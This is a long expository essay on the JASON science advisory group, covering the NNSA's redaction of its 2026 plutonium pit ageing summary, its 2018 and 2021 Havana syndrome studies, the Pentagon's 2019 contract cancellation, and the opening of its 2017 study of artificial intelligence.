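Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which opposes expanded pit production, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on science and security, had both requested JASON's summary under FOIA. On 15 July 2026 the NNSA sent them three pages. The copy posted by another watchdog, Savannah River Site Watch, has a legible title page marked "Unclassified" and two pages on which the NNSA had blacked out all the text.

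The agency cited exemption 5, which the Department of Agriculture also used to withhold JASON's report on crops. According to a description quoted by Coghlan, Kovac and Stroud (2026) in *Formal Comments on the Pit Production Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement*, the exemption covers confidential communications between lawyers and clients, material that lawyers prepare for litigation, and deliberations before an agency makes a decision. Only the last has any obvious connection with a study of plutonium.

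The NNSA did have a decision to make, as it was preparing an environmental review of pit production that several of its critics had forced by suing. Advice on whether to build factories could therefore count as part of its deliberations, but most of the withheld text describes the condition of plutonium and the progress of research. Congress had ordered the study, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) points out that the summaries of both earlier pit studies were public. The title page also limited distribution to the NNSA and its contractors, citing "Critical Technology", but the agency did not give that reason when it blacked out the text.

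The redaction looked worse because public comments on the environmental review closed on 16 July, the day after the blank pages arrived. Lawyers for the plaintiffs had written on 6 July to request the JASON study, two other documents and a 30-day extension, and had received no reply. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026) quotes passages from the draft review in which the NNSA used ageing as a reason to make new pits and to reject relying only on the more than 15,000 it has in storage. The public therefore had to comment on that argument without seeing the government's latest independent study of ageing.

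The NNSA released the readable text on 7 August, three weeks after the comment period closed. In *SRS Watch Files PEIS Comment on JASON Report Showing Plutonium Pit Aging* (2026), Tom Clements, the director of Savannah River Site Watch, attributes the reversal to the FOIA requests and a threatened lawsuit. He filed a late comment on 13 August and asked for the full report. The NNSA was still withholding it when Liang wrote in September. As of 22 October, Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government’s dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, knew of nothing beyond the three-page summary.

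Redacting the text probably hurt the NNSA more than publishing it would have. In July, Dylan Spaulding of the Union of Concerned Scientists asked whether the agency was suppressing science that contradicted its programme. The summary, when it later appeared, undercut the case for urgency, but it also recommended establishing production, which the agency could have quoted. JASON could not publish the summary to settle the matter, because the sponsor owns the report.

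Nuclear Watch New Mexico has also sued for a separate internal Energy Department review of how the NNSA manages the pit programme (Horwath, 2026, *Santa Fe nonprofit sues Trump administration over withheld plutonium pit study*). JASON did not write that review.

### What each side takes from the summary

Critics of the pit programme cite the finding that plutonium is ageing slowly. Spaulding and Asplund put the age of the pits in the stockpile at about 37 to 48 years, so even the oldest have reached less than half the 100-year lifetime that JASON estimated for most types in 2006. Savannah River Site Watch's *FOIA Document from NNSA* (2026) argues that there is ample time for more research before deciding on larger factories, and that the South Carolina plant should be delayed. Critics also contrast the 2019 call for speed with the milder wording in 2026, "may be needed".

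Supporters of making new pits can quote the recommendation on production. Fretwell (2026), in *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans*, reported that the NNSA and its critics interpret the study differently. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, argued in 2021 that nobody could prove whether the 40-year-old pits would work, and that the way to remove the doubt was to make new ones immediately.

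One weakness of Mason's argument is that the United States does not test nuclear weapons, so it could not prove in Mason's sense that new pits would work either. New pits would not have decades of radiation damage, but they would come from new factories, while the old designs have a record of successful tests. Critics add that the new pits are for new types of warhead, which would lack that record.

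The argument about lead times is better. The NNSA expects to finish the South Carolina plant between late 2031 and mid-2035, and its employees doubted even that schedule, according to a GAO report that Liang describes. If the Nevada experiments revealed a serious fault in 2035, a country that had waited for that result before building could need another decade or more to respond. JASON's phrase about providing "options" fits this reasoning, which supports having a working production line, though a small one might be enough.

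Both sides make some claims that the text does not support. Nuclear Watch New Mexico wrote that the study showed little, if any, change since 2006, but JASON described ageing effects that nobody had seen before 2010. In the draft environmental review, the NNSA wrote that many pits would need replacing in the coming years, but nothing in the summary supports that timetable.

The summary supports the view that ageing gives the United States no reason to rush now, but that the science is too uncertain for the country to go without any means of making pits. Congress has required a capacity of 80 pits a year, and the NNSA's draft review considers as many as 205, according to Savannah River Site Watch. JASON's two-page summary gives no basis for choosing between those numbers, or between either of them and a lower one such as 20. The full report may contain the margins for each type of weapon,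 which would narrow the choice, but most members of the public and many members of Congress will not see them.

Ageing may also matter less to the decision than the debate suggests. If critics are right that the new pits are for new warheads, the case for the factories depends mainly on whether the country needs those warheads, and JASON was not asked about that. Officials who want new weapons for military reasons could still argue for them if a study found that old plutonium would last another 50 years, but they would lose a convenient technical justification.

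JASON may assess pit ageing again within a few years. A federal statute, *Certification of completion of milestones with respect to plutonium pit aging*, requires the NNSA to seek a JASON assessment by 2030, with reviews by another advisory committee every two years until then. The 2026 study might satisfy the requirement. But NNSA's *Draft Pit Production PEIS* (2026) schedules the next estimates of pit lifetimes for fiscal 2030, so a later study would have new figures to check.

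## The Havana syndrome reports, 2018 to 2022

Late in 2016, US diplomats and intelligence officers in Havana began reporting strange noises and pressure in the head, followed by dizziness, headaches and trouble thinking. Similar reports later came from China, Vienna and many other places. The press called the condition Havana syndrome, and the government calls the cases "anomalous health incidents". Some officials suspected that Russia or another adversary was using a directed-energy weapon, a device that beams microwaves or sound at a person.

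The State Department commissioned two JASON studies of Havana syndrome, in 2018 and 2021. Several other panels also studied it, so outsiders can compare JASON's conclusions with those of other experts, which is rarely possible with its secret work.

### The recorded sounds, 2018

In 2018 the State Department wanted to know quickly what could have produced the sounds and other sensations, and how it could protect people in their homes. According to JASON's *Acoustic Signals and Physiological Effects on U.S. Diplomats in Cuba* (2018), the group received two days of briefings and eight sets of recordings, and interviewed an embassy employee who had experienced one of the events. It also had a University of Pennsylvania team's published examination results for 21 people, a few later case reports and some unpublished medical data. It did not consider incidents outside Cuba.

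Sixteen of the 21 patients heard a high-pitched sound, and three heard nothing. JASON knew of only one case, in May 2018, in which someone recorded the sound as the symptoms began. The recordings were therefore much more useful for studying the noise than the illness.

The most useful recordings were two phone videos from an employee's home. The noise was annoying but not painful, and it seemed to stop when the employee closed the back door. The television and a video call worked normally during the noise. The Jasons split the recordings into their component frequencies and found evenly spaced peaks in most of them, a pattern produced by a rapid train of pulses. The pulse rate differed between recordings and varied from second to second.

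Insects make such sounds by scraping a row of teeth on their bodies, at a rate that depends on the temperature and the insect's size. Alexander Stubbs, a biologist at Berkeley, pointed the group to a katydid called the robust conehead. Its call was a fairly good match, but JASON did not know whether it lived in Cuba. The Indies short-tailed cricket does live there, and a clip of a male recorded in the Florida Keys matched the Cuban sounds closely once JASON allowed for echoes in the rooms. One feature of the clip did not fit. JASON suggested that this was because the Florida cricket was young, since the parts that make the sound wear with age.

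The insect explanation is reasonable, but it rests on a single online recording of the species, and nobody had a full library of Cuban insect calls. JASON acknowledged that it had not identified the species beyond doubt. It had medium-to-low confidence that the sound came instead from worn bearings in a machine such as a concrete vibrator, which shakes air bubbles out of wet concrete.

JASON was much surer about what had not made the sounds, and had high confidence in ruling out microwave and ultrasound pulses picked up by the phone's electronics. Pulsed microwaves can make a person hear clicks or buzzing (the Frey effect) because each pulse slightly warms tissue in the head, which suddenly expands and sends a pressure wave to the inner ear. A phone has no inner ear, so the microwaves would also have had to interfere with its circuits in a way that happened to produce the same noise at a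 similar volume, which JASON judged "highly unlikely". The injuries were also hard to explain by ultrasound, since doctors who use it to destroy brain tissue need to put the device in direct contact with the patient.

JASON did not determine what caused the symptoms. It accepted that the suffering was real and that some test results were hard to fake. For example, ten of the 21 patients had abnormal reflex movements of the eyes, which made a harmful exposure more likely. But doctors had no measurements from before the patients went to Cuba and no suitable control group, and they examined the patients an average of more than six months after exposure. JASON thought that psychogenic illness, in which stress or fear produces real symptoms without a physical cause, might explain important aspects of the cases. It also could not rule out that an adversary had played harmless sounds as a decoy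 while making people ill in some other way.

JASON proposed some cheap tests of its cricket theory. Investigators could hang up a sheet with an ultraviolet lamp to attract insects, or play the calls of a hunting bat and listen for whether the noise stopped.

The State Department kept JASON's report secret for almost three years. A version heavily redacted under FOIA exemptions became public in September 2021, and BuzzFeed News contrasted it with a very different report from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which the State Department had also commissioned. The department had allowed the Academies' report, which favoured microwaves as an explanation, to appear in December 2020, nine months before JASON's.

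### Two hundred cases, 2021

By 2021 nearly 200 people had reported incidents, and the State Department asked JASON to examine all the available evidence, look for possible causes and advise on monitoring. JASON finished its report, *An Analysis of Data and Hypotheses Related to the Embassy Incidents* (2022), in October 2021 and made small corrections the following February. The department supplied accounts of incidents up to May 2021 and sensor readings from some of the sites, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) provided early results for 65 patients. Two of the report's appendices remain classified, one as secret and the other as top secret and compartmented.

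JASON found ordinary explanations, such as noisy appliances, colds and the onset of headaches, for 85–90% of the incidents, which left 20 to 30 cases without one. The accounts were too uneven for statistical analysis, so JASON sorted them by judgement, and some of the ordinary explanations may be wrong even though they are plausible.

JASON saw "no compelling evidence" of traumatic brain injury in the medical data, though it warned that NIH might reach a different conclusion with more patients. It had been told that the brain scans were normal but had not seen them. It also identified 29 people with similar experiences and asked for their results, but only six had agreed to share them. Their balance tests looked no different from those of 12 control subjects, but six patients are too few to support a firm conclusion. Clearances and an official need to know could not get JASON the other results,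 because the patients had to consent.

Common illnesses could explain some of the remaining cases but could not easily explain the clusters. JASON used the example of vestibular migraine, which causes dizziness and, in about half of patients, strange sounds or ear pressure. It expected about 3.5 of some 11,000 overseas staff to have a first attack each year, compared with roughly five unexplained incidents a year. At a post with 100 people, however, the expected number was 0.03 a year, so first attacks of migraine could not account for several cases at one embassy within a year. JASON cautioned that a cluster of some odd illness somewhere is much more likely than a cluster of any particular illness. It pointed out that embassies in Colombia and Haiti had unusually many car accidents, but that some embassies will always rank highest.

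JASON then worked out what a weapon would have to do. Most victims had been indoors and well away from other people, and many said the sensation came from one direction or faded when they moved. A weapon's energy would have to pass through walls from tens of metres away, strike an area a few metres across, leave phones and televisions working, and cause lasting harm. JASON used these requirements to rule out X-rays and similar radiation, sound at any frequency, and radio waves below 500 megahertz or above 30 gigahertz. It could not rule out short radio pulses between those frequencies, but thought them unlikely.

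The Frey effect is far too weak to injure the brain mechanically. A barely audible pulse warms the tissue by about 1.7 millionths of a degree and creates a pressure of about 0.65 pascals. Sound at the threshold of pain reaches about 200 pascals. A stress of about 7,800 pascals, which is 12,000 times the barely audible pressure and about 40 times the painful one, carries a 50 percent chance of mild brain injury. Stronger microwaves can damage tissue by heating it, but the victims would have felt their skin get hot, which did not fit their accounts.

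In a 2012 accident, a US destroyer with its radar on passed within about 100 metres of a Norwegian coast guard ship, setting off fire alarms and disturbing the Norwegian ship's instruments. Several sailors felt a brief warmth on their faces. Nobody reported an illness that day, but headaches, fatigue and other complaints followed after the crew began to worry about the exposure. Some of those who complained had been inside the ship, where the radar could not have reached them. Doctors who examined crew members months later found them healthy. The case doesn't exclude a weapon that uses different pulses, but it shows that fear of microwaves can produce symptoms very like those embassy staff reported.

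JASON found it "not possible to conclude at this time" that the events were attacks causing physical harm. It left open the possibility of harassment, in which an adversary uses unpleasant sounds or sensations that do no direct damage but lead to a lasting balance disorder. It also told its sponsor that the government's response might be adding to victims' stress, and recommended installing radio sensors at selected posts.

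### What the other panels saw

A National Academies committee reported in December 2020 that pulsed radio-frequency energy, which includes microwaves, was "the most plausible" explanation for the illnesses, ahead of tropical disease and psychological causes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microwave energy probably made U.S. diplomats in Cuba ill, report finds* (2020). The committee did not identify a source for the energy.

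In early February 2022, the intelligence agencies released a summary from their own panel of scientists, engineers and doctors. *Complementary Efforts on Anomalous Health Incidents*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, notes that the panel was to study mechanisms, not who might be responsible. The JASON study began circulating the same day, Lillis reported for CNN in *US intelligence community report says ‘pulsed electromagnetic energy’ could cause Havana Syndrome*.

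The agencies addressed the question of responsibility separately. The U.S. Intelligence Community published its main assessment in March 2023, and the National Intelligence Council (2024) prepared an update that came out in January 2025.

| Review | Evidence | Question | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JASON, 2018 | Recordings, one interview and medical data, from Cuba only | What made the sounds? | Probably crickets; cause of illness unknown |
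| National Academies, 2020 | Mainly unclassified medical evidence | What caused the illness? | Pulsed radio energy most plausible |
| JASON, 2021 | About 200 case files, group data on 65 patients, classified material | Which causes fit the evidence, and how can embassies monitor them? | Most cases ordinary; radio energy unlikely in the rest |
| Intelligence panel, 2022 | Classified material on cases with four core features | What could produce those features? | Pulsed radio energy plausible; ultrasound only at close range |
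| Intelligence assessments, 2023 and 2025 | Intelligence on adversaries and weapons, medical research | Was a foreign actor responsible? | Very unlikely |

### Why they disagreed

JASON's first report conflicts with the Academies' conclusion less than it seems to, because JASON explained a set of recordings, while the Academies tried to explain an illness. Crickets could have made the noise on the phones even if something else made people sick. JASON had found that no *single* source of energy could produce both the recordings and the injuries, but this did not rule out the use of microwaves. The Academies' conclusion was also weaker than the headlines suggested, because the explanation they considered most plausible could still be improbable.

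JASON's second report is harder to reconcile with the intelligence panel's, since both groups had classified information and looked for a mechanism. But the intelligence panel studied only people with a sudden onset of sound or pressure, simultaneous vertigo or similar symptoms, a strong sense of direction, and no known medical or environmental explanation. JASON started with everyone who had filed a report, although it gave more weight to the unexplained 15% when it tested possible weapons. The groups could therefore agree that a small number of cases were puzzling.

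The two panels also set different standards of proof. The intelligence panel asked whether radio pulses could cause the core features, most of which are immediate sensations. JASON also required a well-documented way for the pulses to cause lasting harm without noticeable heat. It dismissed much of the literature on subtle microwave effects because the results were not reproducible or did not apply to humans. The intelligence panel relied partly on accounts from people accidentally exposed, and acknowledged a "dearth of systematic research". A radio weapon might therefore meet the intelligence panel's standard but not JASON's.

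Some disagreement remains after these adjustments. The intelligence panel thought that radio signals could travel hundreds of metres and pass through most building materials with some loss, whereas JASON doubted that a beam would stay focused after going through a wall. The panel found signs of nerve-cell injury in samples from a few victims. In JASON's data, two blood markers of such injury were higher on average in patients than in controls, but not significantly. The panel also held that psychological and social factors alone could not explain the core features, while JASON thought the symptoms could come from physical injury, disordered function, a psychological response or a mixture. A redacted version of the panel's full report, *Anomalous Health Incidents* (IC Experts Panel, 2022), became public in 2023, but both groups' classified evidence is still withheld, so outsiders cannot tell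 whether the panel saw something that JASON did not.

The assessments of foreign responsibility can be consistent with either position, because a radio weapon could be feasible without anyone having used it on diplomats. In 2023 five agencies judged a foreign role very unlikely, and two others judged it unlikely, with low confidence because of gaps in the intelligence. JASON had no mandate to investigate Russian spies and could not determine from physics what they had been doing.

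The State Department also kept other government scientists waiting for evidence they needed. It commissioned an investigation by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention at the end of 2017 but did not give the agency unredacted medical records until November 2018, according to the National Security Archive (2021), a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

### The dispute in 2026

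Official opinion in Washington has moved towards the weapon theory. In *Investigating the Intelligence Community’s Conclusions on Anomalous Health Incidents*, a December 2024 report for a House intelligence subcommittee, Crawford (2024) argued that the 2023 assessment lacked analytic integrity. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the departing director of national intelligence, withdrew both that assessment and its update. Lillis reported in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’* that Gabbard's office accused the analysts of leaving out relevant intelligence, suppressing alternative views and relying on an ethically flawed medical study. These are serious complaints about how the analysts worked, but none is evidence of an attack.

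The complaint about medicine may also apply to JASON, which relied on early data from NIH. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, said that the 2023 assessment had mischaracterised an NIH study, according to New India Abroad. But the results that NIH researchers published in March 2024 agreed with JASON's reading. Their scans showed no differences in the structure of patients' brains or in the connections between brain regions, Michigan Public (2024) reported, though such scans cannot exclude every kind of injury.

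In July 2026 the Pentagon announced nearly $3 million in compensation and changed the name of its team on the incidents to the Directed Energy Bio-Effects team. DefenseScoop (2026), a defence technology publication, took the name as a sign that the team would focus on directed-energy weapons. The payments do not establish what caused the incidents, because Biden administration officials who doubted Russian involvement had also thought that victims deserved compensation.

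The most important new evidence is a device that US agents secretly bought in late 2024. CBS News reported that it fits in a backpack, emits pulsed radio energy and contains Russian parts, and that the Pentagon had been testing it for more than a year. CNN reported that people inside the government were still debating whether the device was connected to the incidents, and that some were sceptical.

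This discovery is more awkward for the intelligence agencies than for JASON. In 2023 the agencies had found no credible evidence that a suitable weapon existed. JASON had sketched a powerful microwave pulser built from commercial parts in an appendix to its 2021 study, and calculated that batteries a person could carry would run it for about an hour. JASON objected that nobody had shown how the pulses could cause lasting injury without heating the skin. It never argued that such a machine was impossible to build or hide.

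So far JASON's findings have mostly held. Crickets remain a good explanation for the Cuban recordings, but they explain little of what was reported later, since far fewer reports involved audible sounds by 2021. Officials still attribute the great majority of incidents to ordinary causes. JASON's judgement that radio weapons were unlikely to explain the rest is the finding most open to doubt. Published tests of the device could overturn it if they showed that its pulses injure animals at levels a person would not feel as heat. The people who told CBS News about the Pentagon's tests gave no details.

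## The Pentagon's 2019 cancellation and the rescue

In the spring of 2019 the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which had taken JASON on after its 2002 break with DARPA, decided not to renew the contract the group depended on. Its public explanation was a few sentences about cost. The NNSA, which relied on JASON for studies of nuclear warheads, kept the group going for the next two summers, and Congress told the Pentagon to take JASON back.

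### March to June 2019

MITRE had held a five-year umbrella contract for JASON since March 2014. In November 2018 the Pentagon invited bids for the next one, on essentially the same terms. An official told Aftergood that the Pentagon had planned to announce the winner in mid-March. Instead, it cancelled the competition on 28 March, three days before the old contract ran out.

Hilton (2019), in *Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011*, told MITRE on behalf of the Pentagon's purchasing office that a new umbrella contract did "not make economic sense at this time" because the research office now needed one study instead of several. The Pentagon would ask MITRE for a proposal for that study, on electronic warfare (jamming and other uses of radio and radar signals against an enemy), and expected the work to take place around Washington, not in La Jolla. It would not extend the task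 order that paid for JASON's management, and the electronic warfare order would cover only the management needed for this study.

The management order expired on 30 April, and the press soon reported that date as the deadline for JASON to close. Hilton's letter does not mention the date or order the group to close. She wrote that the government did not intend to cancel JASON's spring meeting, though its agenda and purpose would be affected. MITRE still took the letter as an instruction, and told Defense One that it was "ceasing our support of the JASON program" (*The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program*, 2019).

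Hilton also enclosed an amendment that would have extended the old umbrella contract, presumably so that the Pentagon could order the electronic warfare study. The amendment needed MITRE's agreement and may never have taken effect, because the Pentagon spokeswoman Heather Babb said in April that the contract had expired at the end of March.

The cancellation became public on 9 April. Jim Cooper, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on nuclear weapons, asked Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, the head of the NNSA, whether she knew that the Pentagon had "summarily terminated" JASON's contract. She replied that she knew something was going on and had asked her staff to find out more. The NNSA was then planning three JASON studies, on ageing plutonium, the detection of nuclear explosions and the cybersecurity of operating equipment. Her answer suggests that the Pentagon had not consulted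 her agency, one of JASON's main customers.

In late April JASON still had no sponsor. Gizmodo's *Pentagon’s Independent Science Research Group, the Jasons, Is Set to Disband* quoted the group's vice-chair, Ellen Williams, who had told Science magazine that senior officials across the government wanted to extend the contract for a year. But she saw "a very real chance" that the group would in effect disband soon after its spring meeting and never recover.

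On 25 April, the NNSA offered JASON a contract similar to the old one except in length, according to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019). The contract would start on 1 June and last eight months, and JASON had until 11 May to accept. The agency said that it and others had important studies under way or scheduled, and that a gap could harm them. Leone (2019), in *NNSA Deciding What to Pay JASON in New Contract*, reported that the NNSA had not settled the price and had not ruled out dropping the group after 31 January 2020.

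On 3 May a bipartisan group of senators and representatives wrote to Patrick Shanahan, the acting defence secretary. Their letter, which FAS posted, thanked the NNSA and asked Shanahan to help find JASON a long-term home, either in one of two Pentagon offices or at the NNSA. They asked why the Pentagon had cancelled the contract, and what evidence showed that buying a single study would be cheaper, be more efficient and improve the work. They also asked whether two assessments that Congress had ordered, on electronic warfare and on plutonium, would still arrive on time.

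The NNSA signed its contract with MITRE on 6 June, five weeks after the management order lapsed. Federal Compass' *Contract Award to Mitre Corporation for Program Management and Logistic Support* dates the first task order to 25 June. JASON held its summer study, and the journal Nature expected it to produce around a dozen reports for various agencies.

### Why other agencies lost JASON too

The NNSA and the National Science Foundation had not decided to drop JASON, but they could order studies only through the Pentagon's umbrella contract, and the single-study contract offered in its place had no provision for other agencies. The foundation had approached the group only that March, about whether overseas researchers it funded might pose security risks.

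In principle, each agency could have written its own contract with MITRE. The accounts of the next umbrella contract make it fairly clear that the obstacle was the cost of maintaining the group between studies. Federal Compass's *Program Management and Logistic Support to the JASON Program* lists an April 2021 order worth $30.7 million, which paid for management until its successor began in March 2026, at a little over $6 million a year. In June and July 2022 the government placed 11 smaller orders, apparently one for each study, for between about $164,000 and $410,000, with an average of about $258,000. A year of running JASON therefore costs about as much as 24 average studies.

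No agency with a single question would pay that much. A person familiar with the programme told Defense One that JASON was set up to produce 10 to 15 studies a year and could not run on one, and the later prices support this. The Pentagon's offer would have closed the group even if nobody there intended it. Babb correctly said that the research office had "not terminated" its contract with MITRE, but letting the contract expire would have been enough to close JASON.

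### Three explanations

Babb's official explanation to Defense News was that the research office's requirements had changed, that it needed only one study, and that ending the open-ended contract made "the most economic sense for the department". She said the Pentagon remained committed to independent technical advice and could still buy single studies from JASON.

This may reflect a fair complaint. An office that wants one study has little reason to pay for secure rooms and staff that a dozen other agencies use. It is unclear how the agencies divided the overhead before 2019. According to Levinson's *Pentagon's Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition*, contract records attribute all the spending from fiscal 2014 to fiscal 2018 to the Pentagon. But other agencies were also paying for studies, so some of their money probably went through the Pentagon. If the research office thought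 its share was too large, it could have asked the others to pay more before cancelling. Gordon-Hagerty's answer to Cooper makes it unlikely that anyone had asked the NNSA.

The cancellation is hard to take seriously as a way to save money. JASON cost about $7 million a year, or one hundred-thousandth of a Pentagon budget of $700 billion, and that spring the department requested $9 billion more for research and engineering than the year before. Babb gave no estimate of the savings in her statement and did not explain the timing. The Pentagon had spent more than four months on a competition for a contract covering many studies, and changed its mind about two weeks after it was supposed to announce the winner.

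The one remaining study was on electronic warfare, and the letter of 3 May mentions that Congress had already required an independent assessment of electronic warfare programmes. If the Pentagon meant that assessment, the research office no longer wanted any JASON studies for its own purposes. That would support Babb's statement that its requirements had changed, but would not explain why.

Mike Griffin, the under secretary who ran the research office, could have explained the refusal, which Federation of American Scientists commentary later attributed to him personally. But when Aftergood contacted Griffin's office in April 2019, it would not discuss the matter, and the official who had explained the contract to Aftergood did not know the reason. The silence encouraged people to suspect the worst, but it is weak evidence of anything because officials decline to discuss routine decisions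 as well as embarrassing ones.

Aftergood suspected that the Pentagon had stopped paying for JASON because the group was too frank. It was offering "the opposite of cheerleading", he said in WAMC's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*, and he told Physics World that its disagreements with government policy had probably played a part. He thought it a mistake to lose blunt outside advice when the Pentagon was starting ambitious work on artificial intelligence, quantum computing and hypersonic missiles.

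His evidence was a pattern of government moves against science advisory panels. The Navy had recently abolished its own research advisory committee after 73 years, and Nature's *Support the JASON science-advisory group* noted that the Environmental Protection Agency had disbanded or restacked several of its science panels. But the critics did not identify any JASON report that had angered Griffin's office, or any official who had complained about one. In 2002, by contrast, JASON had refused a specific demand.

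The NNSA's offer of a contract within a month is also evidence that the Trump administration as a whole did not want to silence JASON. The agency was part of that administration, and it made the offer even though it was about to receive JASON's views on its own plutonium programme. Russell Hemley, JASON's chair, declined to blame politics when POGO interviewed him, and spoke of the group's "remarkable stability" under successive administrations. This is weak evidence, because he was looking for a sponsor at the time.

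Some people in Washington doubted that JASON was worth the trouble. A former intelligence official told Defense News that he or she had seen one JASON study in more than a decade, and that its findings "didn't really represent reality". The official saw no sinister motive in the cancellation. Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon and National Security Council official, thought it unwise to cut off access to scientists with clearances, but wanted to know who had commissioned JASON's studies and whether policymakers had found them usable. One disappointing report is weak evidence against a panel that had written hundreds. The fact that an intelligence official saw only one in over ten years is a better reason for doubt, although it must be partly because sponsors control who reads the reports.

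Indifference fits the evidence best. Griffin's office apparently had no questions of its own for JASON and did not want to maintain the group for everyone else. Retaliation remains possible, and a document from the research office could prove it.

### Congress sends JASON back to the Pentagon

Commenting on the May letter, the Federation of American Scientists argued that it would be pointless to force JASON on a sponsor with no interest in its work. The House of Representatives' version of the annual defence bill avoided this problem by requiring the defence secretary to seek a contract supporting JASON through the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees buying and maintaining equipment, instead of through Griffin. The Senate's bill had no such provision, but the Senate accepted the House's with changes, and the U.S. Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for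 Fiscal Year 2020* (2019) became law on 20 December 2019.

The Act directs the Pentagon to engage JASON "on an ongoing basis" on science, technology and national security. The subjects include ways to defeat "existential and technologically-amplified threats", which is broad enough to cover engineered diseases or dangerous AI as well as missiles. JASON had worked for the government for almost 60 years under contracts alone, with no statute requiring the Pentagon, its largest traditional sponsor, to use it.

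The NNSA's agreement was due to end on 31 January 2020, six weeks after the Act passed, and the Pentagon had no contract ready to replace it. Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year* reported that month that the agency would continue its $5 million deal for up to a year while the Pentagon worked to restore the old arrangement. Levinson puts the extension at up to $10.4 million. The NNSA had paid MITRE $12 million through the contract by the time it ended on 30 March 2021.

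For those 22 months JASON depended on an agency whose work it was reviewing. The buyer on the contract was the NNSA's Defense Programs office, which is responsible for the warheads. JASON sent its 2019 letter on plutonium ageing about two months before that contract was due to expire. Nature's editorial had complained in May that "lurching from one short-term contract to the next" was a bad way to run a group that advises on long-standing national issues.

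The government would have had trouble replacing the Jasons because they had the clearances to assess the plutonium in detail but did not work in the weapons programme. The same editorial's claim that only the Jasons had these clearances goes too far, since scientists at the weapons laboratories also hold them and do most of the research.

Despite the new law, the Pentagon requested no money for JASON in fiscal 2021. This may have been because budgets take a long time to prepare, but it hardly suggests that the office that was supposed to take over was enthusiastic. The House added $3 million for the group's overheads, and the *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (U.S. Congress, 2021), which became law on 1 January 2021, authorised it. An authorisation only permits spending, and the money has to come from a separate appropriations act. The sum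 would have covered about half a year of management at the rate the government paid from 2021.

By then the Pentagon had announced a new competition for the managing contract. On 28 November 2020 it confirmed that it would invite proposals in December. According to Levinson, only non-profit organisations and federally funded research and development centres could compete, and the winner would need premises cleared for top-secret work. Only MITRE bid. The Pentagon signed a contract with MITRE on 31 March 2021, the day after the NNSA's contract ended and two years after Hilton's letter.

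Levinson's figures suggest that the cancellation made little economic sense. Spending on JASON under the old contract and its extensions came to $46.2 million between fiscal 2014 and late 2020, and held steady at an average of $6.6 million a year before and after the cancellation. The Energy Department, which includes the NNSA, became the main payer from fiscal 2019. The cancellation therefore moved much of the bill from one department to another and saved taxpayers little or nothing.

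### Who has run and paid for JASON since 2021

MITRE has held the umbrella contract throughout, and any federal agency can again order a study under it. In 2021 the Pentagon named its acquisition and sustainment office as the sponsor, as Congress had intended. But HigherGov lists the research and engineering office as the awarding agency for both the contract and the management order that began in March 2026. If that is right, JASON is back with the office that dropped it. The label may be a database error, though, because the same listing reproduces the 2021 announcement and one of its fields still uses the name of an office that the Pentagon split up in 2018.

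By mid-2026 the government had set aside $46.0 million of the $52.3 million in orders under the contract, about two-thirds of it for management. The contract's description includes cybersecurity, space systems, unusual sensors, pulsed power (electricity released in very short, intense bursts) and plutonium. JASON was still working through MITRE in March 2026, when it completed its latest plutonium study for the NNSA.

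The group's current leaders are harder to identify than its accounts. Hemley and Williams led it in 2019, but the Pentagon's 2026 notice about the next contract lists only purchasing officials.

JASON also needs an organisation willing to host it. MITRE was the only bidder for the NNSA's contract in 2019 and for the Pentagon's in 2021, and the work is a tiny part of its business.

The Pentagon extended the deadline for placing orders under the present contract from 31 March to 27 August 2026, and does not appear to have announced a successor. After August, agencies would need a further extension or a new contract to commission more studies. HigherGov (2026) lists JASON's current management order as running until 28 February 2027, six months after that deadline. This gives JASON more time than it had in 2019, when its management money ran out a month after the umbrella contract.

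## JASON's 2017 study of artificial intelligence

In 2016, three years before it dropped JASON, the Pentagon's research and engineering office asked the group how close anyone was to building general AI. JASON replied in January 2017 with *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*. The Jasons saw no sign of a revolution in general AI, and wrote that claims of existential threats seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. They also argued that the most successful kind of AI was weak on reliability for mathematical reasons. As of December 2026, their judgement about general AI is out of date, but reliability is still a problem.

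### Four questions about general intelligence

JASON used "AI" for work on specific tasks, such as recognising faces or translating text. It used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a machine that could perform any intellectual task a person can and sustain long-term goals of its own.

The sponsor was mainly interested in AGI. Its written request complained that robots worked reasonably well in structured settings but performed poorly in the open, uncertain ones that matter to the military. The sponsor concluded that researchers had to develop a science of general intelligence, and asked JASON four questions.

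| Question | JASON's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Have researchers made the breakthroughs that would let machines acquire knowledge in a general way? | "Generally speaking, no" |
| Can they build elements of general intelligence for reasoning and planning in large, uncertain settings? | Deep learning works in some of them, notably city driving, but without general intelligence |
| Do they understand human social thinking well enough to build machines that people trust and that can represent users' goals? | No on trust; considerable potential on goals |
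| Can people trust AI agents to perform correctly, and verify that they do? | Methods of verification are immature |

The fourth question cited an open letter of January 2015 in which the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and others welcomed AI's benefits but warned of dire consequences.

JASON's advice was presumably not what the sponsor hoped for. The official who arranged the briefings had called the project a "Study on Artificial General Intelligence", but JASON told his department to keep its AGI spending "modest" and to put significant money into AI that helps people do their jobs.

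### Seventeen unclassified briefings

Seventeen people briefed the panel over three days in June and July 2016. Nine were academics and seven were officials from the Pentagon, the military research offices and the National Science Foundation. The only one from a company was Peter Norvig of Google.

Every briefing was unclassified. The study covered only basic research, and the Jasons heard nothing about AI systems that the Pentagon was developing. They therefore did not need their clearances, and any group of capable scientists with the same invitation could have written the report. The report is good evidence of how JASON reasons about AI but no evidence of how it would handle secret material about AI.

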